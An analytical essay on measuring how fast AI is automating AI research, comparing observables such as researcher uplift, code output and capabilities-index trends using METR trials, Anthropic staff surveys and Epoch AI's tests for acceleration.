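Which quantity separates the runs first depends on values that nobody knows well. In statistics, the best experiment for telling rival models apart can likewise depend on parameter values that the experimenter fixed at the start. *Robust T-optimal discriminating designs* (2013) therefore studies versions of the T-optimality criterion that allow for uncertainty about those values, including a Bayesian one. The simplest equivalent for a timeline model is to repeat the calculation under other settings.

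The most important parameter to vary is β, which describes how quickly software gets harder to improve. If β is low, a faster-automating company keeps more of its advantage, so the growth rate should become more informative. The error factors also need testing. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate under alternative analyses of the data, which is wider than the interval used above.

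| Setting | Δ/s for uplift at month 12 | Δ/s for growth rate at month 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Original values | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| β = 0.3 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| β = 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Error factors of 2 for uplift and 1.3 for growth rate | 1.1 | 0.3 |

Uplift ranks first in every row. The larger errors delay its separation date from month 13 to month 19, so the date is much less certain than the ranking. With the original β and the growth rate's error kept at 1.17, uplift's error factor would have to exceed 5 for the growth rate to separate the runs better at month 12.

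The separation date also depends on the threshold. For uplift, a threshold of 1, which accepts weaker evidence, gives a date between months 7 and 8, while a threshold of 3 gives month 17. A government deciding whether to prepare for fast automation might reasonably act on the weaker evidence, since waiting nine more months would use up about a third of the time remaining in run A.

These tests all use only Kwa's equations and assume that the study measures researcher uplift. A study of coding alone would introduce additional error, because it is uncertain how much of the research is coding and how much AI helps with the rest.

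### A different dispute needs a different measurement

Now suppose both forecasters accept a 1/v of 2.6 but disagree about how much extra labour speeds up research. One sets α to 0.108 and the other to 0.315. Both set α + ζ to 0.9, so labour's share of research is 12 percent for the first and 35 percent for the second, which are the ends of Kwa's range.

If computing power and the difficulty of finding improvements stay fixed, doubling the speed of software research requires an uplift of 2^(1/α). That is about 600x for the first forecaster and 9x for the second.

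Yet neither of the previous observables distinguishes the runs. After a year, uplift is 2.72x in one run and 2.74x in the other. The index is rising by 14.1 and 14.4 points a year, a difference of 0.1 standard errors. As in Kwa's sensitivity analysis, labour's share makes little difference while computing power is growing quickly.

The two observables are informative in combination. If computing power stays on its trend and the measurement allows for ideas getting harder to find, then

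speed-up of software research = uplift^α

and dividing the logarithm of the speed-up by the logarithm of the uplift gives α. An uplift of 10x should speed up software research by 1.3x if α is 0.108 and by 2.1x if α is 0.315. Measuring only the uplift would leave α unknown, and so would measuring only the speed-up.

The uplift needed to separate the forecasters depends on the measurement errors. If researchers could measure the speed of software research to within a factor of 1.17 and uplift to within a factor of 1.5, the two measurements would separate the forecasters once uplift reached about 5.6x. But an index measures overall progress, and subtracting the growth of training compute to isolate software increases the proportional error. At today's growth rates, an error factor of 1.17 in overall progress becomes about 1.28 in software progress, which raises the required uplift to about 13x.

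There is already some evidence of this kind. Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12x, according to Cotra, who estimates that AI has made software research 2 to 3 times as fast. These figures imply an α of 0.28 to 0.44, far above 0.108. Allowing for ideas getting harder to find would raise α further, since researchers would have needed more output to reach the same speed. If staff exaggerate their uplift, the true α is also higher than the calculated one.

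Extra computing power for experiments could make the estimate of α too high. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers have been sped up has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute. If uplift is 12x, the speed of software research has doubled, and research compute is on its trend, then α is 0.28. But if the company had doubled its research compute relative to the trend, the extra compute would explain most of the speed-up, and α would be only 0.04. Settling this dispute therefore requires measuring uplift, the speed of progress and research compute.

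Davidson reads the news from Anthropic in a similar way, asking about each link in the feedback loop separately. He thinks a roughly twofold speed-up from labour, without matching growth in computing power, rules out the strong view that a shortage of compute makes extra labour nearly useless. He does not think it rules out the view he finds more plausible, that the shortage becomes serious somewhat later.

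Davidson also points out that people who doubt that AI labour caused the acceleration should conclude that a given amount of research effort now produces more progress than they had thought. This would be evidence about how hard it is to improve AI, the subject of a third possible dispute.

Suppose, then, that the forecasters agree on everything except β, with one choosing 0.3 and the other 0.9. They share a 1/v of 2.6 and an α of 0.225. After a year, uplift is 3.0x in the first run and 2.6x in the second, which is well within the error. The index, however, is rising by 19.0 points a year in the first and 12.5 in the second. This table compares the three disputes:

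| Parameter in dispute | Rival values | Δ/s for uplift at month 12 | Δ/s for growth rate at month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation velocity | 1/v = 1.5 or 4.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Effect of labour on research | α = 0.108 or 0.315 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Difficulty of improving software | β = 0.3 or 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.6 |

In the dispute about β, the growth rate separates the runs after about eight months, if the index can show the current rate. A measurement covering the whole year would show a smaller gap, of 1.5 standard errors at month 12, but would still be much more informative than uplift.

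Good historical data might settle this third dispute even sooner. Software progress is already speeding up at the start of the low-β run and slowing down at the start of the high-β run, so the runs also imply different growth over the past year. Existing estimates are too uncertain to distinguish between the runs, so both values of β remain plausible.

An observable is therefore diagnostic only relative to a particular dispute. Uplift is the best measurement for finding out how quickly automation rises with effective compute, but by itself it is nearly useless for finding out whether the resulting labour will speed up research. A government that can pay for only one study needs to choose the question before it chooses what to measure.

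### Levels and trends

An observable can also be more informative when researchers measure its change instead of its level. Suppose an AI company's staff overestimate their uplift by 40 percent in every survey. Each survey gives the wrong level, but the ratio between two surveys is correct.

Suppose the error factor of 1.5 for uplift comes from a bias and random noise. The bias is the same in every survey, but its size is uncertain by a factor of 1.46 (one standard error). The noise differs each time and has an error factor of 1.15. The squares of independent errors add in log units, so together the two give a factor of about 1.5. Comparing two surveys removes the bias but includes the noise twice, so the trend has an error factor of 1.22.

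Runs A and B start at the same uplift, so the gap between their trends equals the gap between their levels:

| | Run A, month 12 | Run B, month 12 | Error factor | Δ/s | Separation date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level of uplift | 4.6x | 2.2x | 1.5 | 1.8 | Month 13 |
| Uplift relative to today | 2.8x | 1.3x | 1.22 | 3.8 | Between months 7 and 8 |

The trend separates the runs about five months sooner than the level does. In general, a trend from two equally noisy surveys is more accurate than a level if the constant bias is larger than the random noise. Testing the trend also makes refitting harder, because a defender of run B gains much less by raising today's uplift when the test concerns only the change.

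METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report, but some of the faults it found would cancel out when surveys are compared over time. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because earlier research had shown that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Framing and poor calibration may affect successive surveys in much the same way. A small sample adds random noise, which gets worse when two surveys are compared.

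The form of the bias also affects which measure cancels it. Staff might exaggerate their gain, which is uplift minus 1, by a constant factor, rather than their total speed. If they double every gain, a true rise from 1.67x to 4.6x appears as a rise from 2.3x to 8.3x, and the ratio between the surveys is too high. The modeller should then use the trend in uplift minus 1. In Kwa's model, this trend also depends only on v and the growth of effective compute, so the rivals do not have to agree about today's uplift.

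The disadvantage is that noise matters more, because at 1.67x a 15 percent error in uplift is an error of nearly 40 percent in the gain. With the same random noise as before, this trend separates the runs after nine to ten months, later than the trend in uplift but earlier than the level.

Neither version works if the bias changes. After a year, run B would look like run A if staff exaggeration had slightly more than doubled. The AI Futures Project relied on the trend in Anthropic's staff surveys, assuming the bias had not grown significantly. That assumption is hard to check because enthusiasm about new models, pressure from managers or a different group of respondents could all change the answers. In METR's survey of people's AI use, METR's own staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other subgroup. If they made up a larger share of respondents in the next survey,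 measured uplift would fall even if everyone's work had stayed the same.

Respondents to that survey, asked with the same wording for each date, estimated that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, and they expected a factor of 2.5 in March 2027. Their estimated gain therefore rose from 0.3 to 1 in the first year, but they expected it to reach only 1.5 in the second. If these answers measured researcher uplift, and effective compute grew 13-fold a year, the first year would imply a 1/v of 2.1, between runs A and B, and the forecast would imply 6.3, slower than run B.

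This is much weaker evidence than two surveys a year apart. The respondents gave all three answers at once, so the 2025 figure depends on memory, and they may have found it easier to notice past progress than to imagine more of it. Asking the same people the same question in March 2027 would test whether the gain had followed their forecast or kept growing at its earlier pace, which would take the factor from 2 to about 4.3.

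Experiments can measure change without relying on people's impressions. The 1.8x figure from METR's pilot with a fixed research task is a ratio between the uplifts from two AI models, and such a ratio is enough to distinguish run A from run B. In run A, a researcher using the AI of month 12 should work 2.8 times as fast as one using today's, and in run B only 1.3 times as fast. Testing the old and new models side by side also keeps the task and the type of participant the same, although the result applies only to research that resembles the task.

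Kwa suggests other ways to estimate the automation velocity from changes over time. Researchers could have older models attempt the work that people now give to newer ones, or count the tasks AI takes over each year. The errors in these methods would differ from those in surveys, so results that matched the surveys would be more convincing than another survey of the same staff.

Measuring a trend requires a starting point. A company that runs its first survey at month 12 learns only the current level, to within a factor of 1.5. To estimate the trend, it must either ask staff to recall the previous year or wait for a second survey. A missing starting point is easier to recover in experiments with AI models, provided the developer keeps the old models available.

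## Measuring how much AI speeds up researchers

Researcher uplift is the best quantity to measure in a dispute about the automation velocity, but estimates from the past year range from barely above 1x to about 12x. They differ partly because AI improved a lot over that year and helps some people more than others, and partly because people have measured several different quantities and called them all uplift.

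Greenblatt distinguishes three kinds of uplift in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026). Serial uplift is X if a company would be indifferent between keeping its AI and having all its employees work X times faster at everything without AI. Parallel uplift is X if the company would be indifferent between keeping its AI and having X times as many employees of similar skill. Current-work uplift is how many times as long last week's work would have taken without AI.

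A 10x parallel uplift is worth much less than a 10x serial uplift, because ten people have to divide up the work and coordinate. Cotra compares a 10x serial uplift to putting researchers in a bubble where ten days pass for every day outside, and thinks Anthropic probably couldn't have sped up its research this much by hiring any number of people. Current-work uplift can be large even when serial uplift is small, because last week's work may include tasks nobody would have bothered to do without AI. Serial uplift is the right input for models of research speed, and it is what Kwa means by "researcher uplift".

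### Randomised trials

METR (2026) reported two randomised trials of AI coding tools. In the first, which ran from February to June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent, so coding uplift was about 0.84x. The developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster. AI has improved too much since then for the slowdown to be evidence about current tools, but the trial is still good evidence that people can misjudge whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

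The second trial began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut the time per task by 18 percent for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial (a coding uplift of 1.22x, with a confidence interval of 0.92x to 1.6x) and by 4 percent for the 47 new recruits (1.04x, with an interval of 0.92x to 1.18x). Both intervals include 1x, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

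METR thinks the true uplift was probably higher, because the developers who expected the most from AI were the least willing to work without it. Some refused to join, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent told METR they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said he or she avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

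If developers hold back the few tasks that AI speeds up most, a study can miss most of the speedup. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. AI cuts eight of them to 9 hours and the other two to 1 hour, so all ten take 74 hours instead of 100, an uplift of 1.35x. If the developer submits only the eight, METR would compare 72 hours with 80 and find an uplift of 1.11x.

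Task times were also hard to measure because some developers worked on something else while an AI agent ran. Others gave up on tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers abandon the longest tasks, the average time without AI comes out too short, which again makes AI look less helpful.

A larger trial of the same design wouldn't fix this bias. For the new recruits, the confidence interval implies an error factor of only about 1.07, so adding developers would mostly make a biased estimate more precise. Repeating the trial and looking at the trend wouldn't fix it either, because the bias grows as AI improves and people hold back more tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) calls the method unreliable for this reason.

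METR is considering other designs. Giving everyone the same task, as in its pilot with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6, stops people from choosing tasks to suit the trial. Assigning each developer to work either with or without AI for the whole trial would also reduce this problem, but would make recruitment harder and the results less precise.

Transcripts of people working with AI are a cheaper source of speedup estimates. METR (2026) took 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff, all from January 2026. An AI judge estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI, and METR compared this with the time the staff had spent. The time savings ranged from about 1.5x to 13x. However, these figures cover only the work that people chose to give to Claude Code. If those tasks would have taken half of someone's hours without AI, a 13x saving on them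 speeds up the whole job by only 1.9x.

### Surveys of technical workers

The median respondent in METR's 2026 survey reported working 3 times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Both can be true if researchers use AI for extra work that is worth less than the time it would have taken by hand. Suppose a researcher used to spend a 40-hour week on core work. With AI, she spends 20 hours on core work that AI doesn't help with and 20 hours on dashboards and extra checks that would have taken 200 hours by hand. Without AI, the same week's work would have taken 220 hours, or 5.5 times as long. But if the dashboards and checks are worth only as much as 30 hours of core work, she has produced 50 hours' worth of value in 40 hours, or 1.25 times as much as before.

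METR asked respondents how long they would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI, which is close to serial uplift. It also asked how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them, which is close to parallel uplift. METR expected larger answers to the second question, because splitting work among people is inefficient, but the answers weren't clearly larger. Respondents may therefore not reliably distinguish the two kinds of uplift even when the questions are worded to separate them, and a loosely worded question about productivity is unlikely to measure either one well.

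The answers may also be too high. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may be unusually keen on AI. Seven respondents reported gains of at least 10x on two or more measures of value. METR was able to check public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. However, the median respondent would give up 29 percent of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because employers receive most of the benefit.

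### Anthropic's staff surveys

Anthropic's staff use its best models before anyone else does, so their uplift matters more for forecasting than that of open-source developers. According to the AI Futures Project, heavy users of Claude Code reported a median uplift of 1.25x in September 2025. Forum user wunan pointed to November figures in which power users reported a median of 2x and a mean above 3x with Opus 4.5. The higher mean suggests that a few people reported very large gains. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives a median of about 4x among 130 research staff in March 2026. According to Cotra, staff were informally reporting about 12x by late 2026.

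The surveys aren't strictly comparable, but the direction is clear. In March, Anthropic asked how much more people produced on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. That wording should exclude most dashboards and extra checks, but Anthropic still expected the true figure to be somewhat lower because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

In April 2026, Greenblatt's best guess for serial uplift at Anthropic was much lower, at 1.55x, or 1.75x for research engineering alone. He believed that well-informed employees would put it closer to 1.5x than to 4x. He wrote that if he came to believe the uplift was 4x, his median forecast for the Automated Coder would move from four years away to about 1.3 years, mostly because he would conclude that AI was already closer to automating research than he had thought.

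The surveys also affect safety decisions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's models had saturated most of the company's autonomy tests. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to argue that Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher.

Proposals for better surveys differ on whom to ask. METR recommends asking managers or people who study productivity, who may judge the gains more objectively than the people using the tools. Greenblatt would ask employees who understand exactly what each kind of uplift means, even if they aren't a representative sample. A survey could ask either group how much value the company would lose without AI, but only people close to the work can say which tasks they would have skipped without it.

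### From code output to researcher uplift

Counts of merged code don't depend on anyone's impressions, but Anthropic calls its eightfold rise in code merged per contributor "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Kwa worked out what the rise implies for researcher uplift.

He starts with a standard formula for output that needs two inputs:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

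Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, and has nothing to do with the β that describes how hard software is to improve. If AI doesn't help with other work, and code output rises by a factor of M, researcher uplift is

U = M^β

With M at 8 and β at 0.5, U is √8, or 2.83x.

This formula assumes that researchers keep spending the same share of their time on coding. Whether they do depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. If a unit of code takes 1 percent less time to produce, relative to other work, researchers increase their ratio of code to other work by σ percent. When σ is zero, they need the two in fixed proportions. When σ is 1, the share of time spent on each stays the same. When σ is above 1, researchers shift time from other work to coding as coding gets faster, because code can replace some of that work.

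Let g be the coding uplift, the factor by which AI increases the code someone writes in an hour. If researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most research, then

U = [β·g^(σ − 1) + 1 − β]^(1/(σ − 1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ − 1)

At σ = 1, these reduce to U = g^β and M = g. Kwa solved the equations for different values of σ, keeping M at 8 and β at 0.5:

| σ | Coding uplift | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
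|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 0.7 | 12.5x | 32% | 2.80x |
| 1 | 8.0x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 1.5 | 5.7x | 70% | 2.86x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |

Researcher uplift hardly changes, although the coding uplift needed to explain the same data varies by a factor of nearly five. In the first row, researchers code 23.3 times as fast but spend only a third as much time coding, so they write 8 times as much code and use the time they save for other work. In the last row, they code only 4.8 times as fast but spend much more of their time coding.

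### Why some measurements survive a change of model

An estimate of research speedup based on code output depends little on σ, because code output already reflects how researchers responded to faster coding. A low σ makes each extra line of code less useful, but it also means that AI must have sped up coding enormously to produce so many lines, and these two effects nearly cancel. Coding uplift doesn't reflect the researchers' response, so the modeller has to predict that response using σ, whose value is unknown.

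The cancellation is almost exact at 8x by coincidence. For values of σ near 1, Kwa finds that changing it by a small amount Δσ changes the logarithm of U by about

β(1 − β) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] × Δσ

The bracket is zero when M is e², or about 7.4. Solving his equations for other measurements shows what happens further away:

| Measurement | Researcher uplift if σ = 0.5 | If σ = 1 | If σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
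| Code output up 3x | 1.9x | 1.7x | 1.6x |
| Code output up 8x | 2.75x | 2.8x | 2.9x |
| Code output up 30x | 3.5x | 5.5x | 8.5x |
| Coding uplift of 8x | 2.2x | 2.8x | 4.5x |
| Coding uplift of 30x | 2.9x | 5.5x | 15.5x |

Code output is a better measure of researcher uplift than coding uplift is throughout, but by 30x it no longer gives a precise estimate. It therefore becomes less informative about researcher uplift as AI improves, unless the company also measures σ.

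Measuring σ may be fairly easy. In Kwa's results, the share of time researchers now spend coding ranges from 17 to 83 percent, so even a rough study of how they spend their week would narrow the range. Kwa thinks σ is at least 0.5, because a lower value would require a coding uplift above 23x and researchers who hardly code any more. He can rule out zero because strictly fixed proportions would limit code output to twice its old level. An observable can therefore be very good for estimating one parameter even if it is poor for estimating another.

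The uplift estimate is stable across values of σ, but it is sensitive to the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. If they spent 30 percent of their time coding, 8x code output implies an uplift of 1.9x, and if they spent 70 percent, it implies 4.3x. Kwa chose 50 percent because it was roughly the median of what people he asked considered reasonable. Records of how researchers spent their time before AI would therefore help improve the estimate.

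### Verbose and barely useful code

The calculation so far treats every line of code as equally valuable. Kwa also tried a version in which AI speeds up high-stakes code much less than low-stakes code. If researchers split their coding time equally between the two before AI, 8x output implies an uplift of about 23x on low-stakes code, 2.8x on high-stakes code, and 2.5x for the researcher overall. Raising the low-stakes share from 30 to 90 percent lowers researcher uplift from 2.66x to 2.33x.

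AI may also write more lines of code to do the same thing. In METR's first trial, developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. If we take 1.83 as a central estimate, which Kwa calls "sketchy", Anthropic's real increase would be 4.4x. Researcher uplift would then be 1.84x to 2.08x in the version with two kinds of code.

The timing of the increase suggests that verbosity explains only part of it. Output per person was 2.5 times the baseline in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, and Kwa has the impression that the newer models aren't much more verbose. But he concedes that people who work much faster may stop reading their code, which could let it grow longer than it needs to be.

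Some of the new code does new things that are barely worth doing. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing a project's entire statistical analysis for a single sanity check. Such code must have some value if people choose their tasks sensibly. Someone who uses AI to do a task 25 times faster, when they could have spent the time writing core code by hand, must think the task is worth at least 1/25 as much as core code that would take equally long by hand. But that is a very low minimum, and people may not choose sensibly. Coding with AI can be fun, so researchers may do more of it than their research needs.

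Anthropic calculates the average by dividing its code by the number of people who have contributed any in the past twelve months, so the average would rise if occasional contributors stopped coding, even if nobody worked faster. Kwa thinks this is unlikely to have had much effect. The figure is also a mean, so it doesn't show what happened to the median contributor.

Kwa estimates that coding agents alone give Anthropic's researchers an uplift of about 2.5x, not counting any help with other work. If AI also made non-coding work 1.3 times as fast, the basic 2.83x would become 3.22x. His colleague Nate Rush agrees that an uplift of 2x is plausible but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on a single metric. If AI code is 1.5 times as verbose and about half of it has very little value, there is only about 2.5 times as much useful code, which implies an uplift of 1.6x. Anthropic could do a lot to resolve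 this by checking a sample of old and new code for how much each line accomplishes and whether anyone still uses it.

The share of work that AI does is even harder to convert into an uplift. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measure of how much AI research AI performs. Under Kwa's rule of 1/(1 − f), a share of 90 percent would mean an uplift of 10x, but only if tasks are weighted by how long they would have taken people before AI. If the 90 percent includes work that nobody would otherwise have done, the uplift is much lower. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog quoted Greenblatt's October 2025 guess that engineers at a company where AI wrote 90 percent of the code would be less than twice as productive.

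### From researcher uplift to research speed

Faster researchers still have to wait for experiments. Greenblatt's rule of thumb for software research is

research speed = researcher uplift^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

The exponents add up to 1, so making everyone 4 times as fast and giving them 4 times the computing power makes research 4 times as fast. If computing power stays on its usual trend, doubling research speed takes an uplift of 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5x.

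This explains how Kwa could infer an uplift above 2x a few months after Anthropic had said that AI was well short of doubling its overall pace of progress. It also shows how much automation can happen before a company reaches such a threshold. If half of researchers' time went on coding and AI helps with nothing else, an uplift of 3.5x requires a coding uplift of about 12x, which Kwa says basically means automating more than 90 percent of coding.

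The conversion depends heavily on the exponents. Greenblatt considers a labour exponent of 0.3 or 0.7 somewhat plausible:

| Labour exponent | Uplift needed to double the speed of software research | Uplift needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10x | 21x |
| 0.55 | 3.5x | 5.3x |
| 0.7 | 2.7x | 3.7x |

Kwa's eight-parameter model gives labour even less weight, at 12 to 35 percent of the combined exponent. One reason may be that its labour exponent also covers hiring, and extra people are worth less than faster ones. If doubling the number of researchers is only as good as making them √2 times as fast, as the AI Futures Model roughly assumes for coders, Greenblatt's 0.55 for speed becomes about 0.28 for headcount. With the compute exponent still at 0.45, labour then has 38 percent of the combined exponent, only slightly above Kwa's range. Anyone comparing exponents therefore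 needs to check whether they refer to serial labour (speed) or parallel labour (headcount).

The last column of the table is higher because better algorithms are only one source of AI progress. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of it to algorithms and a third to larger training runs. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, then

overall speed-up = 2/3 × speed-up of software research + 1/3

To double overall progress, software research has to go 2.5 times as fast, which takes an uplift of 2.5^(1/0.55), or 5.3x. An uplift of 4x, the figure from Anthropic's March survey, would make overall progress about 1.75 times as fast.

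Anthropic's own conversion is far more conservative. The company estimated that doubling overall progress would take about ten times the uplift it was observing, or roughly 40x if that means the 4x in the survey. Greenblatt was very sceptical, and understood the AI Futures Model to require only about 8x. With his split between algorithms and training runs, 40x corresponds to a labour exponent of about 0.25. He also suggests that Anthropic may have expected staff to report a 40x uplift in its survey by the time progress doubled, without believing they would be 40 times as productive. A company that uses uplift to decide when to take precautions needs to say whether it means reported or actual uplift, because its threshold could otherwise be several times too high.

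### Working backwards from overall progress

In November 2026, Cotra ran the calculation in reverse. She started with METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, and asked how much faster the researchers must be working if AI was responsible.

She reasons that software has to improve about 2 to 3 times as fast, because larger training runs still contribute part of overall progress at their old rate. She then assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally, which gives labour an exponent of 0.5. The required uplift is therefore the square of the software speed-up, or 4x to 9x.

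Cotra's range is higher than the 3.5x from Greenblatt's exponents because hers is for doubling overall progress, while 3.5x doubles only the speed of software research. Greenblatt's own figure for doubling overall progress, 5.3x, is within Cotra's range. Changing his labour exponent from 0.55 to 0.5 raises that figure to 6.3x, so their assumptions are nearly the same.

Cotra estimates that the uplift needed today may be about 10x, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Greenblatt deliberately leaves this effect out, since the calculation describes the speed of research at a single moment. The size of the adjustment depends on how long the faster pace has lasted. Suppose software efficiency was growing 5x a year and then starts improving 2.5 times as fast. After three months, it is 1.8 times as high as it would otherwise have been. If the difficulty of further improvement rises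 with the square root of software efficiency, research has to be 1.35 times as productive to keep up the pace, and the required uplift rises from 6.3x to about 11x. After six months, it would be 21x. Cotra's 10x is therefore reasonable if the acceleration is recent, but too low if AI has sustained the full acceleration for much longer, unless ideas get harder to find more slowly than assumed here.

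She notes that 10x is surprisingly close to the 12x that Anthropic's staff report, but calls her own figure very uncertain. The match is less close for the part of the acceleration that AI caused, which Lifland and colleagues put at 1.7x. With Greenblatt's constants, and without adjusting for easy ideas running out, a 1.7x acceleration requires an uplift of only 3.7x, while an uplift of 12x would make overall progress nearly 3 times as fast.

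Staff may be exaggerating the uplift, as Lifland and colleagues suspect. The uplift may be real and labour less important than Greenblatt thinks, in which case an exponent of 0.29 would reconcile the figures. Or ideas may have become about 1.9 times as hard to find as they would have been on the old trend. A careful study inside Anthropic that found an uplift near 4x would favour the first explanation, while one that confirmed 12x would leave the other two, which have very different implications for takeoff. If labour matters little, further automation will add little speed until computing power grows. If the easy ideas are running out, more automation can still speed up research, but uplift has to keep rising just to maintain the present pace.

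## Measuring whether AI progress has sped up

Cotra's calculation assumes that the pace of Anthropic's progress has doubled and that AI caused this. A capabilities index can test the first assumption because it scores each new model, and those scores form a trend. Testing the second requires other data, most of which only the companies have.

### Fitting lines and curves

The usual test is to fit several curves to the early scores and see which one best predicts the later ones. The modeller must keep the later scores out of the fitting because a curve with more parameters nearly always matches the data used to fit it more closely, even if its extra bends only follow noise.

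Suppose an invented index gives scores of 100, 107, 115, 122, 137 and 152 at six-month intervals. The modeller fits one straight line to all six scores, then a pair of lines that meet at the fourth score, then a quadratic curve, which accelerates smoothly:

| Fitted curve | Forecast 6 months ahead | Forecast 18 months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One line | 158 | 178 |
| Two lines | 167 | 197 |
| Quadratic curve | 169 | 211 |

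If the next score is 168, the single line misses by 10 points and the others by about 1. Progress has evidently sped up, but the modeller can't tell whether the pace changed once or is still rising. The predictions for those two possibilities are 14 points apart a year later. Since one good prediction might be luck, the modeller adds the new score, refits every curve and predicts again, then compares the curves' typical errors.

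A one-time jump in an index can look like faster progress. Suppose the index rises by 15 points a year, and one unusually large model adds another 7. Someone who compares only the start and end of that year will see a gain of 22 points and conclude that progress is about 1.5 times as fast, but the next year's gain will be 15 again. Fitting the data with two lines that don't have to meet allows for a jump, a change in slope, or both.

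How soon a change of slope becomes visible depends on the error in the fitted slope:

standard error of slope = σ / √(sum of (t − average t)²)

Here t is each model's date in years and σ is the random error in one score. In Epoch AI's data for leading models released between May 2024 and February 2025, the intervals around ECI scores are 5 to 13 points wide, which implies a σ of very roughly 1 to 4 points. If σ is 2 and a new model arrives every six weeks, a year of scores gives the slope to within about 2 points a year, six months to within 5, and three months to within 11. A doubling from 15 to 30 points a year would be obvious after a year but barely detectable after three months.

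### The break in 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applies this kind of test to four series: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, in which an AI has five attempts to submit working code. The researchers compared eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. They judged each curve mainly by its prediction errors over the six months following the data used to fit it.

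Three of the four series showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across them, the best predictions came from one line for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and another for other models. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved 2 to 3 times as fast as other models. But several accelerating curves did about as well on individual series, so Epoch AI could not give a precise growth rate.

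These conclusions held up under several checks. In one, the researchers filled in the days between record-setting models so that a company's more frequent releases would not look like faster progress. They also removed scores to see whether the ranking of the curves changed.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this is because companies had not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at problems that allow so few attempts and no outside tools. But the series includes only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a break in the trend.

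We can't tell what caused the break from its date, because within a few months companies began training models to reason, expanded reinforcement learning, and let models use much more computing power to answer each question. Any of these could have produced the same scores. The three accelerating series also concentrate on mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works best, so progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

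### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR used much more than public scores to assess Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic also shared separate measurements for the main stages of training and forecasts for a future model. METR did not try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them.

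In an assessment published on 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a speedup factor near 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is AECI, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The forum user dprkay (2026) writes in *dprkay's Shortform* that the recent line on METR's graph rises by 29 points a year, so the earlier pace was about 15. The 95 percent interval for the 1.9 ratio, 1.5 to 2.8, covers only random error, and other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9.

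The estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make 1.9 an overestimate of the acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make comparing them misleading.

Allowing for a one-time jump in scores reduces the estimated acceleration but does not remove it. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could see a single step at Claude Mythos, Anthropic's larger line of models, and no other change of pace. Scores for unreleased models make this reading hard to sustain, and including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. When dprkay fitted a jump and a change of slope together, the new slope was still 1.63 times the old one. Moving the break to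 ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview gave 1.69.

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. Progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, so AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase. This fits the AI-driven acceleration of 1.7x that Lifland and colleagues used to revise their forecasts. If AI caused only half of the increase, the AI-driven acceleration would be 1.45x. If METR's 80 percent is right but the total acceleration is 1.4x, the AI-driven acceleration would be about 1.3x.

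This AI contribution still depended on people. METR found that AI working alone could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

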